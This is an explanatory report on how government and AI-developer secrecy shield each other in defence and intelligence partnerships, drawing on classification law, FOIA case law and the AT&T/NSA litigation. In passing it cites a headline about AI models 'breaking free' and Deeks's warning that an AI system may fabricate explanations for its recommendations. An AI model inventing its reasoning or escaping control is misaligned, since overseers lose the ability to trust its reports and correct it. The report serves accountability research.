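# Mutual Secrecy Between Governments and AI Developers in Strategic Partnerships

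## Classified information, trade secrets and the partnerships in question

In 2026 a lawsuit made public more than 400 pages of contract documents between the US Department of Defense and four AI companies, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). Where later versions of the contracts added items to the Pentagon's purchases, the government redacted the descriptions, citing both military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

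Mutual secrecy between governments and AI developers arises when the two work together on frontier models (AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at the time) and each has its own legal grounds for withholding information about the work. The government can classify information, which makes its unauthorised release unlawful. The company can treat information as a trade secret and sue anyone who takes it. An outsider who wants to know what a model can do, or what an agency does with it, may be refused on either ground or both. Sometimes one partner's secrecy also protects the other from scrutiny, an effect this report calls mutual shielding. Most of the law discussed below is American because the best-documented partnerships are American.

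### Four kinds of partnership

In the most common arrangement, an agency buys access to a model, and the developer's engineers usually adapt it to the agency's networks, data and tasks. The practice is older than today's chatbots. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, describes Project Maven as a pilot with leading technology companies to build AI that sifts drone and satellite footage. The Pentagon contracts of July 2025 were worth up to $200 million each. By May 2026 the military had deals with seven companies to use their AI on classified systems, according to the Associated Press' *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* (2026).

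In shared intelligence work, a company gives a defence or intelligence agency data, access or expertise, and may receive secret information in return. The Pentagon contracts involve some of this exchange. The Intercept found that under these contracts the companies could receive briefings on military missions and threats, and that Google was to brief officials on adversaries' AI tactics.

Governments can test AI models without buying them. In pre-deployment testing, a government body evaluates a model before the developer releases it. The main civilian tester in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, built on this kind of cooperation. Under the order, developers are to voluntarily share certain new models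 with the government up to 30 days before other partners get access, according to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*.

The fourth kind of partnership is the national computing project, in which a government contributes money, land, electricity or protection, and a company contributes chips, data centres, cloud services or models. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, suggests a bargain of this sort, in which developers would tell the government about the systems they use internally and get energy and better security in exchange.

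### Who can classify information

In the United States the rules for classification come mainly from the president. President Obama signed the current ones, Executive Order 13526, in 2009, and the Obama White House's *21st Century Government* page carries the text. Four conditions have to hold:

- An official with "original classification authority" makes the decision.
- The government owns or controls the information, or the information was produced by or for it.
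- The information belongs to one of eight categories, which include weapons and military operations, intelligence methods and cryptology, technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems.
- The official can identify or describe damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause.

The expected damage fixes the level. Plain "damage" makes information Confidential, "serious" damage makes it Secret, and "exceptionally grave" damage makes it Top Secret.

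The ownership condition matters most for AI companies. If a company builds a model with its own money and keeps it on its own machines, officials cannot classify it under this order merely because it is powerful. A version adapted for a military customer does meet the condition, because the company produced it for the government, and so do a government laboratory's test results, which belong to the government. (Nuclear weapons data fall under a separate statute, the Atomic Energy Act, which has no such condition.) A contractor's employee who produces something that seems to need classification must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. Officials may also classify a compilation of unclassified facts if together they reveal something damaging, and this rule could easily apply to a long list of test scores.

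Few people hold original classification authority. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) counted 1,661 delegations at 19 agencies. Far more people apply the markings, because anyone who copies or summarises classified material has to carry them forward, often with the help of a written guide. The office examined nine such guides from three organisations that year and found eight deficient in some required element. The sample is small, but the office's director also told the president that overclassification is a longstanding problem.

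The formal limits on classification are strict. Officials may not classify information to conceal lawbreaking or error, to prevent embarrassment to a person, organisation or agency, or to restrain competition. They also must not classify information when there is significant doubt about the need to do so, although this rule creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. Only people with authorised access to the information can use the order's procedure for challenging its classification, but outsiders can request a declassification review or sue for the records. Classification lasts ten years by default and can be extended to 25, a long time in a field where developers replace their models within months. The Public Interest Declassification Board, an advisory body, spent 2025 looking at structural reform of the system, according to its *PIDB Submits 2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2026).

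### Trade secrets and non-disclosure agreements

Under US federal law, information is a trade secret if it has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out, and if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. The owner does not have to register it, get official approval or show that disclosure would harm the public. Protection lasts as long as the information stays secret, but it does not stop a rival from working out the same thing independently. For an AI developer, the obvious candidates are training methods, data preparation and the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves.

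A non-disclosure agreement is a contract and binds only its parties. It can cover more than classification or trade secret law does, because the parties can agree to keep secret things that are neither dangerous nor valuable, such as the fact that a meeting took place. The usual remedy for a breach is a civil suit, whereas leaking classified information can lead to prison. One engineer may be bound by all three at once. A person who joins a classified project signs an agreement with the government as a condition of access, and has usually signed another with their employer.

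Signing an agreement cannot make information classified, and an agency cannot withhold its own records from the public simply by promising to keep them private. Since 2019, however, such a promise has carried considerable weight under public records law.

### What a request for records can reach

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which Congress passed in 1966, lets anyone request records from federal agencies. It does not cover a company's own files, so requesters cannot use it to obtain records that a developer never gave to an agency. Three of the Act's nine exemptions matter most for the records an agency does hold.

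Exemption 1 covers classified records. According to the *Overview of Exemptions* from TTB, the federal alcohol and tobacco tax bureau, an executive order must authorise the secrecy, and the records must be "in fact properly classified" under that order. Marking a record as classified is therefore not enough, although judges generally defer to officials on the damage that disclosure would be likely to cause. An agency may also classify records after someone has requested them, provided that senior officials review them document by document.

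Exemption 3 lets agencies withhold information that other statutes protect from disclosure. Any such statute passed after the OPEN FOIA Act of 2009 must cite the exemption expressly, according to the *Statutory Appendix* to a Supreme Court brief. The Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026) lists those that courts have accepted. Several protect the state, including one on intelligence sources and methods and another on the functions and organisation of the National Security Agency (NSA). Others protect companies, including one on contractors' proposals that never became part of a contract and another on commercial information from cooperative research with federal laboratories. The cooperative research statute also allows a laboratory to withhold some results of the joint work for up to five years, as if a company had supplied them. An agency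 relying on exemption 3 does not have to show that release would do damage, unless the underlying statute requires it.

FOIA's Exemption 4 protects trade secrets, as well as commercial or financial information that an agency received from someone outside the government, if it is privileged or confidential. The Department of Justice's guide to FOIA explains that courts read "trade secret" narrowly, as something tied directly to the process of making a product. In a 2001 case, the federal appeals court in Washington held that information about airbags' features and performance did not qualify. By the same reasoning, a developer's training recipe would probably count as a trade secret under FOIA, while a description of what the finished model can do probably would not. That description could still be withheld under the exemption's second category, confidential commercial information, which is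 much larger.

*Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* concerned the meaning of "confidential" in that category. Since 1974, agencies had applied a test from *National Parks*, under which information was confidential if releasing it would make it harder for the government to obtain such information in future, or would substantially harm the competitive position of the company that supplied it. After 1992, the Washington appeals court applied that test only to information that companies had to submit, and treated information they gave voluntarily as confidential if they did not customarily publish it.

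Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store received in food-stamp payments. The department refused and lost after a two-day trial because the judge found the predicted harm to the stores speculative. The department chose not to appeal, so a grocers' trade association took the case to the Supreme Court. In June 2019 the Court dropped the harm test. SCOTUSblog's *Court gives broad meaning to “confidential” in FOIA exemption* reports a six-justice majority. The majority held that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and provides it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Justice Breyer, dissenting in part, would still have required "genuine harm" to the owner's business, as the Department of Justice's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* summary notes.

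The Supreme Court left open whether FOIA's Exemption 4 requires the government to have assured a company of confidentiality. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* advises agencies to consider the assurance anyway, and accepts that it can be express or implied. The standard is met when an agency has given an express assurance and the company keeps the information private. A confidentiality clause between a testing body and a developer could not override FOIA alone, but it can provide the assurance that the exemption may require. Prices are harder to protect because what the government pays reflects its own actions.

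The exemption still covers only information obtained from outside the government, so an agency's own test findings have weaker protection unless they would reveal what the company supplied. Since 2016, a separate rule has also required agencies to show that they reasonably foresee harm from release. FOIA Wiki's *Foreseeable Harm Standard* describes a case over emails about Guantánamo in which a judge told the Pentagon to explain the harm for each category of internal deliberations it withheld. For business records, the rule restores part of what the Supreme Court removed, though judges disagree on whether the loss of confidentiality is itself enough harm. In August 2026, a district court found foreseeable competitive harm and upheld the withholding of documents that Tyson Foods had filed about climate-friendly beef labels, according to LAW.co's *Environmental Working Group v. Food Safety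 and Inspection Service* (2026).

The US military has withheld or redacted records requested about its use of AI. In 2024, a judge found that the Pentagon had not adequately justified withholding 5,000 pages on its use of AI under an exemption for critical infrastructure (Mealey's, *DOD Must Explain FOIA Exemption In AI Usage Case, Judge Says*, 2024). 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test Are Just Whole Pages* describes a release about a generative AI contractor that consisted of fully redacted pages.

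### State secrets in court

In lawsuits outside FOIA, the government can invoke the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of court on national security grounds. The leading case is *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), brought by the widows of three civilians who died when an Air Force bomber crashed while testing secret equipment. The Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal. The head of the department must formally claim the privilege after personally considering the matter, and the judge must accept the claim if there is a reasonable danger that the evidence would expose military matters. The judge need not always read the document first. Critics of the privilege still cite the case because the report, which became public decades later, described maintenance failures and revealed little about the equipment. Sometimes the privilege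 ends a suit, because the subject is itself secret or because the defendant could not defend itself without secret evidence. Only the government can claim the privilege, but a company sued over secret work for the government may benefit just as much.

### What safety oversight needs to know

Safety overseers are the people outside a project who check whether an AI system is safe and whether its owners use it within the rules: government testers, inspectors general, legislators, judges and independent researchers. They need six kinds of information.

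| Information | What an overseer has to find out | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What the model can do, including with its safeguards off | The developer |
| Test results | Who tested which version, how hard they tried, and what they found | Whoever ran the test |
| Incidents | What has gone wrong, in the laboratory or in use | The developer or the agency, depending on where it happened |
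| Safeguards | What the model refuses, who monitors it, and whether this customer's version differs | The developer, and the agency for any controls it adds |
| Uses | Which decisions the model informs, and who reviews them | The agency |
| Contract limits | What the parties have ruled out, and who can enforce it | Both |

Stix and colleagues recommend that developers share the capabilities, evaluations and safety measures of their internal systems with cleared staff and relevant government agencies. This is a sensible model for the developer's side, and it does not require publishing anything. But when the government is the customer, this sharing would tell overseers little about how the government uses the systems or what limits the contract sets. Even the developer may not know the uses. Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know whether his company's tools had played a part in a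 particular US airstrike in Iran, The Intercept reported. Safeguards can also change with the customer, so overseers cannot assume that test results for a model's public version hold for its military version. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) concerns contract wording about "minimal refusal rates" that OpenAI and the Pentagon say was only in a draft.

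### Legitimate reasons for secrecy

Some of this information should stay secret, most clearly the model weights. Anyone who copies them can run the model, remove its safeguards and pass it on, and nobody can recall the copy. Details of how a company guards its weights deserve protection for the same reason. According to Lawfare, one stated purpose of the June 2026 order is to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries.

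Test reports can contain dangerous technical detail, such as a working attack on a software flaw that hasn't been fixed, or the exact steps a tester used to get a model to help with a biological weapon. Such detail often needs to be secret only temporarily. Under coordinated disclosure, those who can fix a weakness are told first and the public is told later, on an agreed schedule. Test questions are less obviously sensitive, but a developer that has seen them can train a model to pass the test.

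Secrecy can also protect military operations. An enemy who learns what a system watches for, or where it fails, can hide from it or deceive it, and soldiers may die as a result. This risk justifies hiding a target list or a known blind spot, but it is a much weaker reason for hiding whether a contract forbids domestic surveillance.

Companies spend heavily on research that a competitor could copy cheaply. The government has its own interest in keeping that research confidential. According to the Department of Justice's guide, the Supreme Court recognised in *Argus Leader* that private parties may need assurances about their proprietary information before they will cooperate in federal programmes. Such assurances matter especially where testing is voluntary, because a developer that expects its methods to reach a rival can stop submitting its models.

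## How government and company secrecy reinforce each other

When a government and an AI developer are partners, secrecy by one can also protect the other. This mutual shielding can arise because both want the same fact hidden, because one can cite the other's legal grounds for withholding it, or because one stays silent for fear of losing the partnership.

### Shared interests, borrowed grounds and silence

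Suppose a model adapted for an intelligence agency often mistranslates one dialect. The agency wants to hide this from adversaries, and the company wants to hide it from its other customers, so neither has to ask the other to keep quiet. Opponents of openness in AI already appeal to both interests. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025) reports that sceptics think too much transparency would harm trade secrets and national security, among other things.

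When a government and a developer both want secrecy, they may have a good reason. Stix and colleagues want developers to inform government agencies about their internal systems, but would limit public disclosure to matters such as whether an oversight board exists and what procedures it follows, partly because more detail could speed up a race between developers. The public would then depend on the government to notice problems, even where the government was also the developer's customer. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms on secret safety measures* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House was working with AI companies on secret safety measures while the companies pitched ideas for keeping their federal contracts. This secrecy may be justified because published safeguards can be easier to evade, but it would also spare both partners embarrassment if the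 measures turned out to be weak.

Government agencies and companies can use each other's legal grounds for secrecy without sharing a motive. An agency can withhold a fact that doesn't qualify for classification by treating it as a company's confidential business information. A company can respond to journalists' questions about a contract by saying that the work is classified.

Outsourcing makes it easier for governments to rely on company secrecy. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes businesses that take over work the government used to do and then use trade secret law to avoid the openness people expect of government. The article draws on the legal scholar David Levine, whose examples range from telecommunications to voting systems. When an agency buys software instead of writing its own, it may never receive the design documents that anyone could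 otherwise request from it.

Contracts can extend this secrecy to court proceedings. Locate X, a location-tracking tool, came out of a partnership between Babel Street and Venntel, a supplier of phone data to the Department of Homeland Security. Babel Street's contracts said that the tool's data "could never be mentioned in court records" or used as evidence, according to the journalist Byron Tau, quoted by AEI, a Washington think tank. The clause kept a sensitive product out of the news and protected any agency that used it from a judge who might ask whether the agency had needed a warrant.

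Fear of losing the partnership is harder to document, because silence leaves no record. Ashley Deeks (2020), in *Secrecy Surrogates*, points out that companies may avoid questioning American intelligence to protect their relationship with the agencies. Cooperative companies may get early warnings about threats that uncooperative ones do not. The Harvard Law Review chapter *Cooperation or Resistance?* (2018) notes that at least one telecommunications company claims to have lost government contracts after it refused to work with the NSA. Officials also risk losing cooperation, since a developer may stop volunteering its models to a testing body that criticises it in public.

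### The joint veto in numbers

Under a joint veto, a record becomes public only if both the government and the company agree. American law gives companies no formal veto over an agency's records, but agencies normally ask a company for its objections before releasing its information, and the company can sue to block the release. A non-disclosure agreement can give the company something close to a veto.

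Suppose, as an invented example, that a joint project produces 100 records, of which the government would release 60 and the company 50. Suppose also that knowing one partner's choice about a record does not help predict the other's. The company would then approve half of the government's 60, so if either partner could veto a release, 30 records would be released (100 × 0.6 × 0.5). If either partner could release a record on its own, only the 20 that both would withhold (100 × 0.4 × 0.5) would stay secret, and the other 80 would be released.

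Real partners rarely judge independently. Because there are only 100 records, the government's 60 and the company's 50 must have at least ten in common, and could have as many as 50.

| Overlap between the partners' choices | Released if both must agree | Released if either may speak |
|---|---|---|
| As large as possible | 50 | 60 |
| Independent | 30 | 80 |
| As small as possible | 10 | 100 |

A joint veto, which lets either partner block disclosure, does the most damage when the partners want to hide different things. If the government protects its missions and the company protects its methods, the public may learn almost nothing, even though neither partner is unusually secretive. When both want to hide the same things, abolishing the veto would reveal little, because neither would disclose them anyway.

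These counts weight all records equally. The 30 disclosed records could be press releases and invoices, while the 70 withheld include every test report. Partners can also redact part of a record and release the rest, which the calculation does not account for.

### When silence pays

A simple model from the theory of repeated games shows when fear of losing the partnership is enough to keep a partner quiet. Let *v* be what the partnership is worth to that partner in each period, such as a year. Let *d*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight the partner puts on the next period compared with this one. Let *g* be the one-off gain from disclosure, for example a better reputation with the public. If disclosure ends the partnership for good, the partner gives up *dv* next period, *d*²*v* the period after, and so on. These losses add up to *dv*/(1 − *d*), so the partner stays silent as long as

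*g* ≤ *dv*/(1 − *d*).

With *v* = 10, the limit is 90 when *d* is 0.9 and 10 when *d* is 0.5. The weight *d* depends on both the partner's patience and the chance that the partnership will continue. A partner who values next year at 0.95 of this year and sees a 95% chance of renewal has a *d* of about 0.9. If the chance of renewal drops to 53%, *d* falls to about 0.5, and a much smaller gain is enough to make the partner speak.

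Silence should therefore break down when the partners expect the relationship to end. With *d* at 0.9, the limit is about 24 if three more periods are to come, 9 if there is one more, and zero if there are none. If the model is right, disclosures should cluster around expiring contracts and open quarrels.

A long partnership should have the opposite effect, and Western Union's did. *Cooperation or Resistance?* recounts how the telegraph company gave American intelligence agencies copies of all international cables during the Second World War, under Operation Shamrock, and continued for thirty years afterwards without any legal basis. The programme ended after the Senate's Church Committee exposed it in 1976. Patriotism or habit could explain the silence just as well as the model.

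The model assumes that each partner acts as one person, that *g* and *v* are known and constant, that the other side always finds out who spoke, and that its only response is to end the partnership forever. Relaxing these assumptions changes the prediction:

- **Other penalties.** Someone who leaks classified information can go to prison even after the partnership is over, so silence should fail at the end only for facts the partner is free to reveal. The government can also do more than cancel a contract. In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would also force other Pentagon contractors to cut ties with it, according to Rozenshtein's *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* (2026).
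- **Anonymous leaks.** If there is only a one-in-five chance that the other side identifies the source, the expected loss in the first example falls from 90 to 18.
- **Dependence.** A government that badly needs a company may not carry out a threat to drop it. Deeks argues that technology companies can question secret operations for this reason, but only for as long as the government needs them.

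The least realistic assumption is that each partner acts as one person. Employees may care little about a contract that matters a lot to their managers. Google decided not to renew its work on Project Maven after its employees objected. Governments are divided too, since officials see only the secrets they need for their own work. Alan Rozenshtein recalls in a podcast interview that as a government lawyer he could hardly see two feet in front of him (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja 2025, *The Double Black Box*). An inspector general may also have a professional interest in exposing what a programme manager wants to hide.

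The model also leaves out how many people share a secret. In *Deep Secrecy*, Pozen (2010) argues that government secrets vary systematically with how many people know they exist. A test result that ten people have seen is easier to protect than a system that thousands of soldiers use. In *The Implausibility of Secrecy*, Fenster (2014) observes that government secrecy often fails, citing WikiLeaks as an example. The model probably overstates how long large partnerships can keep a secret.

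### Deeks's "double black box"

In the cases so far, someone knew the hidden fact. Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and former legal adviser at the National Security Council, describes a case in which perhaps nobody does. Her book *The Double Black Box* (2025) is about an opaque AI system inside an opaque security state. The outer box is the secrecy of national security work, which hides decisions from the public and, to a large extent, from Congress and the courts. The inner box is the AI system. Deeks explains in Just Security's *The Double Black Box* that its users, and often its programmers, cannot tell how it reached a recommendation.

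She wants officials to uphold four values even in secret: obeying the law, acting competently, answering for mistakes and giving reasons for what they do. Each box makes it harder to check whether they do. After a drone strike that kills civilians, outsiders may not know whether the Pentagon or the CIA was responsible. If an AI system helped to choose the target, investigators may also be unable to say whether the fault lay with an officer, the training data or the developer. The Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, an excerpt from the book, calls this "double unaccountability".

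The inner box is technical opacity, which would remain even if a developer published everything it knew. Trade secrecy is a separate barrier, made up of what the company knows but will not disclose. The two need different remedies, because Congress can order a company to hand over its training records but cannot make a neural network understandable by passing a law.

Deeks proposes a statute modelled on the rules for covert action, under which the president would have to approve high-risk uses of AI and notify Congress. Rozenshtein objected in the interview that this would reduce the government's secrecy but not the opacity of the AI systems themselves. Deeks largely agreed, but argued that officials who expect Congress to ask for explanations have a reason to ensure their systems can provide them. She also warned that a system may make up its explanations.

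Companies can add to the government's secrecy about its use of AI in national security. The Miller Center excerpt notes that the public generally does not know what is in the government's contracts with these companies. Patel (2025), in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, quotes Deeks's warning that companies might misrepresent how reliable their systems are, or refuse to share data and algorithms even with the government.

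### Companies that resist the state

Rozenshtein's article *Surveillance Intermediaries* (2018) describes companies that expose the government to scrutiny instead of shielding it. Companies such as Apple, Google and Facebook hold the data that government surveillance depends on, and they have financial and ideological reasons to resist requests for it. They insist on formal procedure, go to court, design products that are harder to spy on, and rally legislators and the public. This brings secret programmes before Congress and judges who might otherwise never hear of them.

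There is good evidence that companies sometimes reduce government secrecy. In 2016 Microsoft sued the government over secrecy orders, often indefinite, that stopped it from telling users about demands for their data. The Justice Department issued stricter guidelines in October 2017, and Microsoft dropped the case. Deeks reports that senior members of the House Intelligence Committee first learned of Russian attacks on three Senate campaigns when a Microsoft representative described them at a public conference. Companies can also use trade secrecy against the state. When Google refused a subpoena for users' search queries in 2006, it argued partly that complying would endanger its trade secrets, and it eventually handed over only some of the records.

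*Cooperation or Resistance?* quotes Rozenshtein's warning that companies' views on surveillance are often idiosyncratic and that the trust they win by opposing the government may prove unearned. The chapter argues that companies help the government in some circumstances and resist it in others. Microsoft, Yahoo and AOL complied with subpoenas similar to the one Google fought.

Frontier AI partnerships differ from the cases Rozenshtein describes mainly in who pays the company. The companies in his account depended on customers whom the government wanted to watch, and American firms lost foreign business after Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks revealed their part in surveillance. A developer that sells a model to the Pentagon has the government as its customer. Deeks makes the related point in *Can Tech Companies and Local Governments Mitigate Abuses of Government Secrecy?* (2020) that companies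 have a strong incentive to challenge the government, at least where an unaddressed threat would hurt them. A cyberattack can hurt Microsoft directly, but a faulty targeting recommendation hurts its developer mainly if the public hears about it, which gives the developer a reason to keep quiet.

Patel doubts that AI companies will act as a check, because they are pushing hard for national security agencies to adopt their products. Deeks is more hopeful. In a March 2026 lecture that Handrinos (2026) describes in *Accountability Within the Double Black Box*, she counted technology companies among the imperfect outside checks that sometimes have leverage. Rozenshtein's argument is probably strongest when a developer is protecting its ordinary users' data from the government, and weakest when the government is buying the model.

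### Telling mutual shielding from parallel secrecy

Two partners may also keep secrets for separate reasons, without affecting what outsiders can learn about the other. The test for distinguishing this parallel secrecy from mutual shielding is whether a fact about one partner would have come out if the other had not claimed secrecy.

In the example with independent choices, the joint veto keeps 70 records secret. The company alone objects to 30 of them, the government alone to 20, and both object to the other 20. If the company's 30 include records of how an agency uses the model, the company's secrecy shields the agency. If the government's 20 include a failed safety test, classification shields the company from criticism, even though the company would have released the test. Where both object, a record stays secret even if one of them drops its claim, so a requester has to defeat both claims.

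Outsiders seldom see who objected to what, so they have to rely on indirect evidence.

| Evidence | Suggests mutual shielding | Suggests parallel secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | A clause stops one partner from revealing the other's conduct | Each partner promises only to protect information the other supplied |
| Legal ground | An agency cites company confidentiality to hide its own decisions, or a company cites classification to hide its own failures | Each partner's ground covers only its own information |
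| Timing | A company stops publishing certain facts when the partnership begins, or starts again when it ends | The company never published them, even before the partnership |
| Consent | The record comes out once the other partner drops its objection | The holder still withholds it for reasons of its own |
| Correspondence | One partner asks the other to object or to classify | The partners decide separately |

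A contract clause like the one for Locate X is strong evidence that government and company secrecy are linked, because it shows what the parties agreed to hide and from whom. Timing is weaker evidence, since a new administration or competitor could change what a company publishes just as a partnership begins. Silence on both sides proves very little, because developers hid their training methods from rivals long before they had defence contracts and would keep doing so if the contracts ended.

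## Telephone companies and the NSA after 2001

Outsiders now know much about who withheld what in the partnership between American telephone companies and the NSA after September 11, 2001. The journalist Charlie Savage pieced together the partnership's history from leaks, declassified papers and FOIA lawsuits, as he explains on his blog (Savage, in *Power Wars document*). Court filings from the customers' lawsuits provide much of the remaining information.

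### The programme and Room 641A

In the weeks after the September 11 attacks, President Bush authorised the NSA to intercept some international communications without warrants. The New York Times revealed the programme on December 16, 2005, and Bush confirmed it the next day. He described it as a narrow effort aimed at people with known links to al-Qaeda and said he had renewed it more than 30 times. On May 11, 2006, USA Today reported a second programme, in which AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth gave the NSA records of who had called whom. Verizon and BellSouth denied it, and the newspaper later partly backed down. The government neither confirmed nor denied the second programme's existence, but in December 2013 officials acknowledged that the bulk collection of phone records had begun in October 2001.

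The best evidence of how a company helped the NSA came from Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician. On January 20, 2006, he brought internal documents to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. In 2002, a manager had told him to expect a visit from an NSA agent, who would interview a technician for a special job. In January 2003, Klein saw a new room being built beside the telephone switches at AT&T's Folsom Street building in San Francisco. Only employees with NSA clearances could enter the room, known as Room 641A, according to Boing Boing's *How a retired technician handed EFF the proof of NSA mass spying* (2026).

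Klein took over the building's internet room in October 2003 and came across three documents about the wiring. Fibre-optic cables carry data as pulses of light, and AT&T had installed a "splitter" that diverted part of that light into the secret room, Room 641A. This copied the traffic without stopping it from reaching its destination. The room's equipment included a Narus STA 6400, a machine that can search large volumes of data for chosen targets. Klein also learned of similar splitters in Seattle, San Jose, Los Angeles and San Diego.

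According to Wikipedia's *Room 641A*, he never worked inside the room, and a court later found that he could only speculate about what data its equipment processed. His documents were strong evidence that AT&T could copy its customers' traffic, but much weaker evidence of what the NSA kept or read.

### The lawsuit against AT&T

The Electronic Frontier Foundation sued AT&T in early 2006 on behalf of Tash Hepting and other customers. The customers argued that the company had violated the Fourth Amendment and several statutes that forbid carriers from handing over communications without legal authority.

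On March 30, EFF's lawyers told AT&T that they were about to file Klein's documents under seal, and emailed the company copies at its request. Soon afterwards, a Justice Department lawyer joined a call with EFF's lawyers, although the government was not yet a party to the case. He said that the documents might contain classified information and that the court's sealing procedure would not protect them well enough. The next day, EFF filed its motion without its main brief or the documents, as an "empty box", according to Tien (2006), in *Declaration of Lee Tien Regarding Partial Filing of Documents*. It filed the rest under seal on April 5.

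At a hearing in June, the government did not claim that Klein's papers contained classified information. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Hepting v. AT&T Corporation* (2006), the papers stayed sealed because AT&T said they contained trade secrets. This is a clear case of mutual shielding, because a company's commercial claim kept evidence about a government programme from the public after the government had stopped objecting. The practical effect was limited, since much of the material had already leaked or appeared in redacted filings. AT&T may also have had a real commercial interest in hiding the layout of its network.

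Government secrecy protected AT&T too. On May 13 the government asked to join the case and have it dismissed under the state secrets privilege. It made three arguments:

- The subject of the suit, whether AT&T had helped the NSA, was itself a secret.
- The customers could not prove their case without secret evidence.
- AT&T could not defend itself without secret evidence.

The third argument relied on a provision of federal wiretap law. A company that helps with surveillance is immune from the statutory claims if the attorney general has certified in writing that the law requires no warrant. The government said that even the existence of such a certificate was secret. AT&T therefore could not produce one, and the customers could not show that none existed. The government argued that the court could rule for AT&T on this basis.

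Outside court, AT&T cited the same secrecy. In a letter to a Rhode Island utility regulator, AT&T (2006) pointed to the government's state secrets claim. A spokesman told a reporter that the company followed the law but could not comment on national intelligence matters, according to *EFF Charges AT&T Assisted NSA in Surveillance Plan*. Western Union International had responded similarly in 1976, when a House committee investigating NSA interception subpoenaed cable companies. It replied with a letter from the attorney general asking the company to respect the president's claim of executive privilege, according to a document in the Ford Library.

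Judge Vaughn Walker refused to dismiss the Hepting case on July 20, 2006. He reasoned that a fact is not a state secret if people in a position to know have already disclosed it. The government had admitted to a programme that could hardly work without a telephone company, and AT&T had said publicly that it helped with national security when asked. Walker also ruled that AT&T could reveal whether it had a certificate for the interception of calls and emails, at the same level of detail as the government's statements. He wrote that the state secrets privilege "should not serve as a shield" for those statements if they were untrue. He did not allow questions about phone records for the time being, because neither AT&T nor the government had confirmed or denied that programme.

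Walker's method gave the partners considerable control over what counted as secret, because he set aside press reports and Klein's sworn account and relied only on what the government and the telephone companies had admitted or denied. If all of them had stayed silent, the case might have ended. But the companies did not act together. Verizon, BellSouth and Qwest issued denials, and Walker noted that these weakened the argument that AT&T's role had to stay secret.

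### Immunity for the companies

Walker allowed an immediate appeal, and the case went to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Before that court ruled on the privilege, Congress passed the FISA Amendments Act of July 2008. Section 802 required judges to dismiss a suit against a company for helping an intelligence agency if the attorney general certified that at least one of five things was true:

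- The company acted on an order from the secret court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance.
- It had a written certification under the wiretap law, or a similar demand for customer records.
- It acted on a directive under one of several surveillance statutes.
- It had a written request from a senior official stating that the president had authorised the activity and that it was lawful. This ground covered only counterterrorism work that the president authorised between September 11, 2001 and January 17, 2007.
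- It had not given the alleged help at all.

The attorney general could keep the certification secret if he declared that disclosure would harm national security. The judge then reviewed it in private and could not reveal which of the five grounds applied. The public therefore could not tell from a dismissal whether a company had copied millions of emails or done nothing.

Attorney General Michael Mukasey submitted a public certification and a classified one. In the public one, he confirmed the programme that Bush had described and denied the alleged dragnet. Walker dismissed the suits in 2009. The customers had submitted hundreds of pages of public evidence, but he said they were challenging "certifications they are barred by statute from reviewing".

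The Ninth Circuit upheld the immunity in *Hepting v. AT&T Corp* on December 29, 2011, in an appeal covering 33 suits. The customers argued that Congress had given the attorney general unlimited discretion, and that nobody can answer a secret certificate. The judges replied that the five grounds limited his discretion and that the customers could argue against each ground in turn. The customers could do so in theory, but arguing in general terms against every possible ground is a poor substitute for seeing the evidence. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2012.

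The Ninth Circuit also reasoned that customers could still sue the government. Some of the same plaintiffs had done so in September 2008, in *Jewel v. National Security Agency*. Walker dismissed that case in January 2010 because they had not shown that the surveillance affected them personally, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Jewel v. National Security Agency*. The Ninth Circuit revived it on the same day that it upheld the companies' immunity. Snowden's leaks then gave the case a "lifeline", in the words of its lead lawyer (Cohn, in *My Favorite Bit*). It returned to the appeals court in 2015 and again in 2019, when the public could read the plaintiffs' opening brief only in redacted form. The Ninth Circuit upheld a final dismissal in 2021, and the Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2022. The immunity had left the plaintiffs to sue the government, the partner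 with the strongest secrecy claims, and after 14 years they still had no judgment on whether the programme was lawful.

### Informal deals, and the case for protecting companies

In *All the President's Spies* (2008), the legal scholar Jon Michaels argues that the telephone companies' help was part of a wider pattern. After 2001, intelligence agencies made informal arrangements with companies that held useful data, including couriers and money-transfer firms. These companies can often collect information that the government could obtain only through a legal process. Informal deals let officials avoid that process and keep judges and legislators from learning what they are doing. Because the government depends on these companies, Michaels proposes giving the companies reasons to insist on formal procedure, as a check on the government.

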